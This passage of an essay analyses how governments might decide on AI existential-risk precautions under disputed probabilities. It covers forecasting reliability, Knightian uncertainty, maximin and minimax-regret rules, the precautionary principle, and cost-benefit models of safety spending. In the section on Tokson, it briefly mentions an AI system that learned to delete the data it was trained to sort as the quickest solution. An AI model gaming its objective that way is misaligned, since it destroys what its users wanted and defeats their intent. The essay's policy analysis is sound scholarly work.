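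A reliable model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how rare large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The danger from AI depends on technology and politics, which nobody can model in this way.

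Even plentiful records may not be enough to estimate the probability of an event far larger than any recorded. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a curve that researchers fitted to the death tolls of over 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to the whole human race. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorism causes extinction within 50 years. But a slight bend in the curve, far beyond any recorded attack, could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

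Without past cases or a model, an outsider could still trust forecasters who have been right about other things, but a person could exaggerate rare dangers enormously and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment in which one forecaster gives the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better using one standard scoring method, and about a trillion using another.

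This is true of overall scores, but looking only at the 1% forecasts is an easier check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to 300 unrelated events, each with a true chance of one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about three of the events should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. So people can detect large exaggerations if they can find a few hundred rare events to test. They can't find a few hundred that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the obstacle is again the missing reference class.

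There is also direct evidence that such numbers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey described by titotal, 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of extinction by AI before 2100. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Experts who have spent weeks on the question would probably be harder to sway than these members of the public, but the experiment is a good reason to ignore polls of people who have never thought about the question.

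The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that a liberal state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a limit on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a limit would burden particular companies and users, and a government should be able to explain to them why the sacrifice is necessary. Telling them that experts guessed 10% would be a poor explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and they look much harder for reasons why estimates might be too high than too low.

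### Replies to the critique

Defenders of forecasting answer that people who reject the numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer language. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" is making a claim about probability, but readers will differ on what probability the word means. Numbers also make changes in opinion visible. In mid-December 2021, the combined forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, it had risen to 70%, while some commentators were still ruling an invasion out.

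That example is impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind, because wars have precedents and the answer came within weeks. A better argument for forecasts is that they can be useful even if nobody trusts the final figure. If one person puts the risk at one in a million and another puts it at 10%, each can still say how much a day-long national blackout caused by an AI-assisted cyberattack would change their estimate. A government could then learn which warning signs to watch for without deciding who is right.

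The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that human extinction caused by AI has more precedents than the critics admit, because people have already seen parts of it, though never the whole event. AI already exceeds humans in narrow fields such as chess, and one system trained to sort data learned that deleting it was the quickest solution. Less capable species have often died out after a more capable one arrived. Tokson suggests estimating the probability of each part and multiplying these probabilities together.

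It is easy to make mistakes when multiplying probabilities. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Tokson's precedents show that an AI catastrophe is a credible danger, but they are consistent with a probability of either 0.12% or 20%.

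Tokson is more persuasive about legitimacy. The principle that the state may not act on beliefs reasonable people reject would, if applied consistently, invalidate much of existing law. Governments made rules about pandemics and genetically modified crops while reasonable people disagreed about the dangers. However, he also relies on a claim that most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome. In the largest survey, a majority gave that answer under some wordings of the question but not others.

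A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that the uncertainty also applies to their own position. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about something unprecedented, made without a reference class or a validated model. We can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if we can't tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%.

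They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A policy that passes both tests is clearly good, but few policies do. In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a general rule of this kind, which is to keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability one takes seriously.

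In the running example, no option is better than doing nothing at both 0.12% and 20%, so under this rule a government that starts with no precaution should not add any. But no option is better than a long delay at both probabilities either, and the same is true of modest precaution, so a government that already had one of those policies should keep it. The rule therefore preserves whatever policy exists, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

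### Knightian uncertainty

Many economists and philosophers would say that this dispute is about uncertainty, not risk. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities, as in roulette. Under what is now called Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. You could persuade a political scientist to estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but you would be foolish to act on the estimate.

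Some economists deny that the distinction matters, because every choice implies a probability. A minister who rejects modest precaution acts as if the risk were below 2%, whether or not they have a figure in mind. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also behave as if they had estimated the danger from passing cars, without knowing the odds. A choice does show which bets someone is willing to make, but it doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is.

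The line between risk and uncertainty is also blurred. The essay *Risk and uncertainty* quotes a definition of the two from Dominic Roser, who rejects the distinction. Sunstein allows for "bounded" uncertainty, in which people know only the range a probability lies in. A range of 1.99% to 2% is practically risk, while one of 1% to 99% is close to total ignorance. He thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation.

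The running example is a case of bounded uncertainty if we treat 0.12% and 20% as the limits of what is credible and don't assign weights to the probabilities in between. Breakeven analysis still settles the choices on which the optimist and the pessimist agree. They disagree about modest precaution, so deciding whether to take it requires either a single probability or a rule that works without one.

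### Two norms for stating a belief

Some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from how people report their beliefs. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Ngo (2023) writes that people who follow "inside view norms" report what their model of the world implies, while people who follow "Knightian norms" first adjust for the chance that the model is missing something they can't identify. Ngo thinks this adjustment is sensible for subjects like the distant future, where we may not even know the right questions. For example, someone predicting two hundred years ago which science would advance fastest in 2023 could not have thought of computer science.

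People easily misunderstand each other's probabilities. For example, someone might say the chance of doom is 90%, meaning that they have searched for ways to survive and found hardly any. The listener thinks they are claiming to predict the future with impossible accuracy, so they argue about forecasting and never discuss the reasons for worrying about AI. Ngo advises people to describe their models first, and to say whether they have adjusted a number for unknown errors.

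The effect of that allowance depends on what a person would believe if the model were wrong. Suppose an expert's model implies a 90% risk, but the expert thinks there is an even chance that the model is badly wrong. The adjusted estimate is 45.5% if the expert would otherwise put the risk at 1%, and 70% if they would otherwise put it at 50%. One commenter on Ngo's post noted that doubting a frightening model is reassuring only if you have some other reason to think the risk is lower.

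Different norms could explain a twofold gap like this, but they are unlikely to explain much of the 170-fold gap between the pessimist and the optimist. To get from 20% to 0.12% just by doubting the pessimist's model, someone would have to give it less than a 1% chance of being right. Doubt also raises low estimates. If the optimist gives their model a 10% chance of being wrong, and would put the risk at 5% in that case, their estimate rises fivefold to about 0.6%. Knightian humility is therefore at least as much of a problem for very confident optimists as for very confident pessimists.

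Humility can go too far, though. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. In the running example, lowering the pessimist's estimate from 20% to 15% out of humility changes the best option from long delay to modest precaution, although Ngo believes that such adjustments often make little difference to what people should do.

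### Maximin expected value

Some decision rules use the whole range of credible probabilities and don't ask anyone to choose a point within it. The most cautious is maximin expected value, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from a set of axioms in 1989. For each option, you calculate the expected value under the least favourable probability in the range, and then you choose the option for which this figure is best:

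choose the option with the highest value of [lowest expected value over all admitted probabilities].

When the outcomes are losses, this means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the running example, every option's expected loss is highest at the 20% probability. The losses there are 20 for no precaution, 11 for modest precaution and 10 for long delay, so the rule selects long delay.

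The main objection to maximin is that the optimist's opinion makes no difference. However strong the evidence for optimism becomes, maximin favours long delay because its loss is 1 unit lower on the pessimist's figures. The result depends entirely on the highest estimate included in the range. If the upper limit were 15%, the worst-case losses would be 15, 8.5 and 9.5, and modest precaution would be best. If it were Yampolskiy's 99%, long delay would be best, with a loss of 17.9 against 50.5 for modest precaution. People who use maximin because they can't decide which experts to believe must therefore still decide which experts are too extreme to include.

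Following the rule for every danger could also be ruinous. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and can eliminate each one at a high price. After paying for the first, it might have nothing left for more ordinary dangers, including some with a 90% chance of happening. In the units of the running example, 13 precautions as burdensome as long delay would have a combined burden of 104, more than everything at stake.

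This rule is easy to confuse with plain maximin, which ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes. Tokson recommends plain maximin for AI and concludes that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, but that conclusion doesn't follow. Modest precaution and long delay both leave some chance of catastrophe, so the worst outcome under either is a catastrophe plus the loss from the precaution itself. The worst losses are 100 with no precaution, 101 with modest precaution and 108 with long delay, so doing nothing is best under plain maximin. Plain maximin can justify only precautions that rule the catastrophe out. The basic safety requirements that Tokson supports would only make it less likely, so he needs maximin expected value or some other rule that uses probabilities.

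### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage discussed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. An option's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best choice you could have made if you had known the truth. Minimax regret tells you to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Savage compared states of the world, but the rule can be applied to rival probabilities in the same way:

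regret of an option at a given probability = its expected loss − the smallest expected loss available at that probability.

If the optimist is right, the best choice is no precaution, with an expected loss of 0.12. If the pessimist is right, the best choice is long delay, with an expected loss of 10. In each case, the regret of a choice is its expected loss minus that of the best choice.

| Option | Worst expected loss | Regret if the optimist is right | Regret if the pessimist is right | Largest regret |
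|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Modest precaution | 11 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| Long delay | 10 | 7.89 | 0 | 7.89 |

Modest precaution is clearly the best option under minimax regret, because it is nearly the best choice whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. Considering probabilities between 0.12% and 20% doesn't change the result, since the largest regret always occurs at one end of that range. Minimax regret suits the AI dispute well because it counts the harm from too much precaution, such as an unnecessary delay, as well as the harm from too little.

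The main objection to minimising the largest regret is that adding an option nobody should choose can change the answer. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to speed AI up. The optimist expects it to bring a net gain of 9.5, and the pessimist thinks it would raise the expected loss to 30. The best result on the optimist's view is now a gain of 9.5, so modest precaution, with a loss of 1.06, has a regret of 10.56, which is its largest. The largest regret is 10 for no precaution, 17.51 for long delay and 20 for the crash programme. No precaution therefore becomes the best option under the rule, although the crash programme is the worst and nobody has learned anything new about AI. A lobbyist who understood the rule could defeat a safety measure by proposing an extravagant alternative.

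Minimax regret also depends on the range of estimates admitted, but less than maximin does. Raising the pessimist's estimate to 99% would make long delay the best choice under either rule. If the highest estimate admitted were 15%, both rules would favour modest precaution.

### Degrees of ambiguity aversion

Maximin is an extreme form of ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a blue ball. One urn holds 125 blue balls and 125 green ones, and another holds 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the first urn and would still prefer it if green won instead, so the reason can't just be that they suspect the second urn holds too few blue balls.

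Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a model in 2005 that allows for milder aversion. You give each expert's probability a weight, as in linear pooling, but before averaging the expected losses you apply a curve that makes large ones count disproportionately:

score = sum of [weight of each probability × curved value of the expected loss at that probability].

The option with the lowest score is best. One simple curve squares each loss. With equal weights on the optimist and the pessimist, the scores are then 200 for no precaution, 61 for modest precaution and 82 for long delay, so modest precaution is best. It remains best as long as the pessimist's weight is between 0.4% and 75%, compared with 9.5% to 87% under ordinary linear pooling. A fairly moderate dislike of ambiguity thus greatly weakens the case for doing nothing, since even someone who gives the pessimist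 a 1% chance of being right should take modest precaution.

The model doesn't determine how strong the aversion should be. If you cube the losses, modest precaution is still best with equal weights, but if you raise them to the fourth power, long delay is slightly better, so someone could choose the curve to get the answer they wanted.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, describes ambiguity aversion as deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable, and argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for precaution. A risk-avoidant person gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known, because they care more about how badly things could go. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't treat the pessimist's forecast as more likely than the evidence suggests. In a simple version of the theory, a small risk is weighted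 at about twice its probability, which lowers the break-even point for modest precaution from 2% to about 1%. That would persuade someone whose credence was 1.5%, but not the optimist at 0.12%.

### The precautionary principle

When governments regulate uncertain dangers, they are more likely to invoke the precautionary principle than any of these formulas, which they rarely mention. The principle has a weak form and a strong one. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states the weak form, that scientific doubt about a serious or irreversible threat is no excuse for putting off "cost-effective measures" to prevent it. The stronger Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, calls for precautions even when the science hasn't established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

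Hardly anyone objects to the weak form of the precautionary principle. It counters the view that nothing should be done about AI until the danger is certain, but it doesn't settle which measures are "cost-effective", which is the central question when the probability is disputed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the principle is part of general international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI's existential risk. Even if that is correct, a state could meet that obligation either by taking modest precautions or by delaying AI development for a long time.

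The strong form of the precautionary principle seems to give a definite answer, because no AI company can prove that its next model is safe. The Wingspread Declaration requires proof from the developer, while Narayanan and Kapoor require it from the regulator. Neither the developer nor the regulator can supply it, so each principle determines the outcome in advance.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction, because precautions carry risks too. For example, the US government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. The limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year or more than 100. But the expense would leave people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On the more pessimistic estimates, this effect could lead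 to as many as 30 deaths. A government that had to avoid any possible threat to health could neither adopt the limit nor reject it.

Sunstein suspects that people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, so harm from a new drug seems worse than the deaths of patients who waited too long for it. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* applies his criticism to AI and concludes that the principle probably offers little help, since slowing AI down would give up benefits that may be as large and as uncertain as the dangers. This argument defeats the strong form of the principle as a universal rule, but it does not show that the risks of developing AI and of slowing it down are equal.

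One reason to treat them unequally is that a new technology may hold more surprises than the familiar alternative. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who argued in 2013 that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis limited to known risks will make the less familiar option look better than it is. The optimist in the running example thinks modest precaution is 0.94 units worse than doing nothing. If unforeseen problems with AI would add more than 0.94 units to the expected loss from doing nothing, and precaution would prevent those problems, even the optimist should accept precaution. But some surprises are pleasant, and Cowen would add that a world that holds AI back is also unpredictable.

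Sunstein's narrower version, the "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", applies only to potentially horrific risks. It supports extra caution but still takes into account what that caution sacrifices. He compares it to experiments in which people choose a principle for distributing income. Most reject both maximizing average income and making the poorest as well off as possible, and prefer the highest average that leaves nobody below a decent minimum. A government could similarly set a maximum acceptable risk and choose the least burdensome policy that stays below it. On the pessimist's figures, modest precaution leaves a 10% risk and long delay leaves 2%, so a limit of 12% would allow modest precaution while a limit of 5% would require long delay. Such a limit is easy to explain to the public, but officials would still have to decide whose risk estimate to use.

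### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

In *A core precautionary principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) gives a more precise account of when to focus on the worst case. Building on conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice, he argues that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

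Sunstein illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or are shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, it would be reckless to risk your life for an extra $50. He points out that the answer could change if you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million.

On the "yes" side, an AI catastrophe is clearly unacceptable, and enough experts take it seriously to make it a realistic threat. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has reliable probabilities, AI meets that condition too. Their argument against acting on the forecasts therefore supplies a premise for one of the main arguments for precaution. How much people would lose by being careful depends on the precaution. Testing a model for a few weeks before its release delays the benefits only slightly, and even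 a delay of several years would postpone most of them rather than destroy them. A supporter of delay might call that a small sacrifice compared with a future that could last for millennia.

On the "no" side, Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A few years' delay would matter to someone dying of a disease that AI could have helped to cure. We may also know more about the probabilities than the "yes" side assumes. Someone confident that the risk is between 0.12% and 20% already knows enough to accept some measures and reject others.

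Rawls's argument for maximin also fits AI badly because it depends on a cautious chooser being able to secure a tolerable minimum by giving up the chance of something better. No available precaution guarantees such a minimum. On the pessimist's figures, even a long delay leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, so people would sacrifice some of AI's benefits without being certain of survival.

The conditions therefore seem to hold for light precautions against AI, but not for a long delay or a ban. Sunstein warns that limiting the principle to light precautions can make it trivial, since everyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. For AI it is not quite trivial. The optimist values halving the risk at only 0.06, so a measure that required a sacrifice of 0.5 would fail the optimist's test, even though society would hardly notice the loss. Gardiner's principle would still support that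 measure, provided that we doubt the optimist's number and accept a smaller danger instead of a guarantee of safety.

Past uses of the principle are a reason for care. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it, and Elster thought the same of nuclear power, but Sunstein considers both examples badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases. Sunstein still ends up closer to Gardiner than his criticisms might suggest. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive in certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In 2024 he concluded that strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as well as for pandemics, when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability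 and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### Proportionality

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to keep the precautionary principle from ruling out every option by requiring that precautions be proportional to the threat. He divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the standard of evidence that justifies it doesn't also count against it. It is efficient if no other consistent precaution would counter the threat with fewer harmful side effects.

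Consistency prevents people from demanding stronger evidence for the dangers they doubt than for the ones they fear. Suppose a government decides to delay AI for ten years because there is a scientifically plausible way for AI to cause a catastrophe. If it is equally plausible that the delay would cause one, for example by letting a reckless rival take the lead, the same standard rules out the delay. The government could instead require evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it would then need that evidence for AI as well. A few weeks of testing before each model's release is much easier to justify, because it is hard to think of a plausible way for the testing to cause a catastrophe.

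Comparing precautions by efficiency is useful even when nobody agrees on a probability. If independent testing and a licensing system would each halve the risk, but testing would cost 1 and licensing 3, both the optimist and the pessimist should prefer testing. The optimist will still object to paying 1 for a reduction in risk they value at 0.06. Steel's principle narrows the choice to precautions that pass the same test used to justify them and waste as little as possible, but it has no formula for how much to sacrifice to reduce a disputed threat, so that remains a matter of judgment.

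## How much money a given risk justifies spending

Economists have formulas for how much to sacrifice to reduce a risk, but they require a probability and a price for human life. The running example avoids pricing lives by using arbitrary units, with 100 at stake, but a finance ministry needs to know how much to spend in dollars.

### The value of a statistical life

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes how American agencies put a price on saving lives, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life, so the "value of a statistical life" is $10 million. The evidence comes from surveys, purchases of products like smoke alarms and bicycle helmets,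 and above all the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Applying the standard price to AI means extrapolating from small risks to much larger ones. A worker who wants $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would presumably want far more than $1 million to accept a 1-in-10 risk, but couldn't pay $1 million to avoid one. At the standard price, avoiding even a 1% risk is worth $100,000, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Such sums only make sense if people can spread them over many years.

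### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses the same price to calculate a budget for AI safety. He assumes that AI will arrive and does not consider whether its benefits are worth the danger. The people in his model are selfish and give no weight to future generations.

The danger comes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline case. During that period people divide their income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. Everyone then dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, worth *V*. People choose the *x* that maximises

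u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here u(*c*) is the well-being people get from consumption, and β discounts the future by about 1% a year. One more dollar for safety means one dollar less for consumption, a loss of u′(*c*). It also lowers the risk by −δ′(*x*), which is worth that amount times β*V*. If the gain is larger than the loss, people should spend more on safety, and if it is smaller they should spend less. At the best budget the two are equal:

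u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × *V*.

Economists call this a first-order condition. Jones rearranges it to show what the budget depends on. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, then

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 per year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. For a first estimate, Jones uses what he considers low numbers, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Multiplying these by the value of life gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

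A fuller answer requires an assumption about how quickly extra spending becomes less effective. In Jones's baseline, half the risk cannot be removed by any amount of spending, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. In the example in Jones's August 2025 slides, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Each further year's GDP would halve the remaining removable risk. The value of life falls to about 120 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old who dies in ten years loses fewer years than if they died today, and because of discounting. The table shows the budgets Jones calculates, as a share of GDP in each year of the decade.

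| Assumptions | Best budget | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| People also value one future generation the size of the present one | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk of 0 to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". In the abstract of the published chapter,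 he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justifiable in most scenarios.

### A mismatch between years and decades

The budgets in the table are too large even if we accept all of Jones's assumptions. In the baseline, each person gives up 15.8% of income for ten years, or about $134,000 at $85,000 a year. In return, their chance of death falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so people would be paying about four times what the benefit is worth to them.

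The cause is a mismatch of units in both the March 2025 version of Jones's paper and the August slides. The equations count ten years of safety spending when calculating how much the risk falls, but they weigh the value of life, measured in years of consumption, against the loss of only one year's consumption.

For a ten-year period, correcting the mismatch has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget is therefore 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk over the coming decade and 8.3% for a 5% risk. For a 1% risk, with the baseline effectiveness, it is zero. The first estimate also falls, from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years, which would still be about $56 billion a year for the United States.

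Jones's opening argument avoids the mistake. If avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, and the danger is two decades away, people could spend 5% to 6% of GDP a year and break even. This is the most that would be worth spending, because it assumes the whole risk is removed. A programme that removed a quarter of the risk would be worth at most about 1.5% of GDP a year.

Jones also compares AI to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those it threatened. The comparison shows that people will accept large losses to avoid death. But Jones admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount, and the sacrifice was brief compared with a decade of safety spending.

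### What the model implies for optimists and pessimists

The first dollar does the most good in this model, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either. Jones uses this to find when the best budget is zero. By his approximation, people should spend nothing if

effectiveness × years × removable share × risk × value of life < 1,

where effectiveness is now the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate. With the baseline numbers, ½ × 10 × ½ × 120 is 300, so the risk must be at least 1 in 300, or about 0.33%, to justify any spending. The approximation slightly understates how much the first dollars achieve, and the exact threshold in his equations is 0.24%. With the units corrected, it is about 2.4%.

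The optimist's estimate of 0.12% is below all three thresholds, and the average of the optimist's and pessimist's estimates, 10.06%, is far above them. At face value, the optimist should spend nothing, and an outsider who gives both sides equal weight should spend about 16% of GDP even after the correction.

However, Jones's risk all falls within one decade, while the optimist's and the pessimist's forecasts run to 2100. If we spread their risks evenly over the seven and a half decades until then, the risk per decade is 0.016% for the optimist, 1.4% for the average and 2.9% for the pessimist. The average is still well above Jones's own thresholds but below the corrected one. At the baseline effectiveness, an outsider who puts the risk at 1.4% should spend nothing, and even the pessimist should spend only a little over 2% of GDP.

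These answers depend heavily on when the danger comes and whose lives count. If half of the outsider's 10% risk fell in the next ten years, the best budget would be about 8% of GDP. If the risk were spread evenly but people also valued one future generation, as in the last row of the table, the threshold would drop to 0.8% and the best budget for the outsider would be about 6% of GDP. Money spent now might also reduce the risk in later decades, which a model with a single moment of danger can't represent.

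### Averaging risks, not budgets

Each of Jones's simulations finds the best budget for a person who knows the risk exactly. Someone who doesn't know which assumptions are right has to choose one budget for all the possibilities, so the 8.1% average across the simulations isn't necessarily the best budget for them.

In the formula for well-being, the risk only multiplies the value of what people would lose, so the best budget depends on the average risk, as in linear pooling. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be zero or 20%. With the units corrected, the best budgets are zero and 23.2% of GDP, which average 11.6%. The best budget for the average risk of 10% is 15.8%, so a planner who averaged the budgets would spend about a quarter too little.

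For the same reason, the 33% of simulations in which spending nothing was best matter to a planner only because they lower the average benefit of spending.

Experts' opinions about the size of the risk may be linked to their opinions about how much of it research can remove. For example, someone who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous may also think that research can't make it safe. The planner should therefore calculate the removable risk for each expert and then average the results. This average could be much lower than the average risk multiplied by the average removable share.

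### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley use a simpler method. They price a specific package of measures and ask whether it passes the test that American agencies apply to road safety or pollution. The package covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and they expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) by 0.1 percentage points.

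The calculation has four steps:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at the start and the benefit comes ten years later, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

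The package therefore passes, even under assumptions chosen to make that difficult. About 80% of the benefit, in years of life saved, would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley actually expect a reduction of 0.5 points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The result is much closer to failure under a less generous method that values years of healthy life. At $100,000 per year, a reduction of 0.1 points is worth $412 billion, and at $50,000 the package as a whole would fail.

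Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. If preventing the existence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, governments should accept enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They might, for example, pay scientists large salaries not to work on risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters wouldn't tolerate this for long. Shulman and Thornley would count concern for the future only as far as people are willing to pay for it. If each American would contribute $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year for things like refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

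The case for the whole package is much stronger than the case for its AI component. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented outbreaks as bad as Covid-19, which happen about once a century, so the case for them doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events, as the case for the AI measures does.

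But a $10 billion programme is also easy to justify. On the same cautious assumptions, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, which is about a tenth of the optimist's estimate of the risk for the decade and a thousandth of the outsider's. So even the optimist should support the programme if it could remove a tenth of the risk.

### How much safety money can buy

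Effectiveness matters more for research than for most other precautions, because research costs so little compared with the value at stake. If the 100 units in the running example represent about 120 years of consumption, modest precaution costs 1 unit, or more than a year of the whole economy's output. Spending 1% of GDP on research for ten years would cost only about 0.08 units. If that research halved the risk, its break-even probability would be about 0.16%, barely above the optimist's estimate. The optimist and the pessimist could almost agree to fund it if someone could show that it would halve the risk.

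Nobody has shown how much risk a given amount of spending would remove, and the two main studies make very different assumptions about it. Jones calls his lower bound for effectiveness plausible but has no data to support it. In his baseline, $400 billion would remove less than half a percent of the risk. Shulman and Thornley put the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war at 1.85% over the decade, so in their calculation the same sum removes more than 5% of that risk. The effectiveness they assume is about twelve times that in Jones's baseline, which largely explains why their package passes a cost-benefit test while the corrected version of Jones's baseline justifies no spending on a 1% risk.

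To support the 0.1-point reduction, Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ in all the ways we are unsure about. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but only restates it. The claim seems believable for pandemics, where people know how vaccines and early detection work. For AI, it depends on whether researchers can find a way to control systems more capable than themselves.

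Spending also becomes less effective as budgets grow. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either one alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point. Evidence that the first billion dollars did a lot of good is therefore a poor guide to what the hundredth billion would do.

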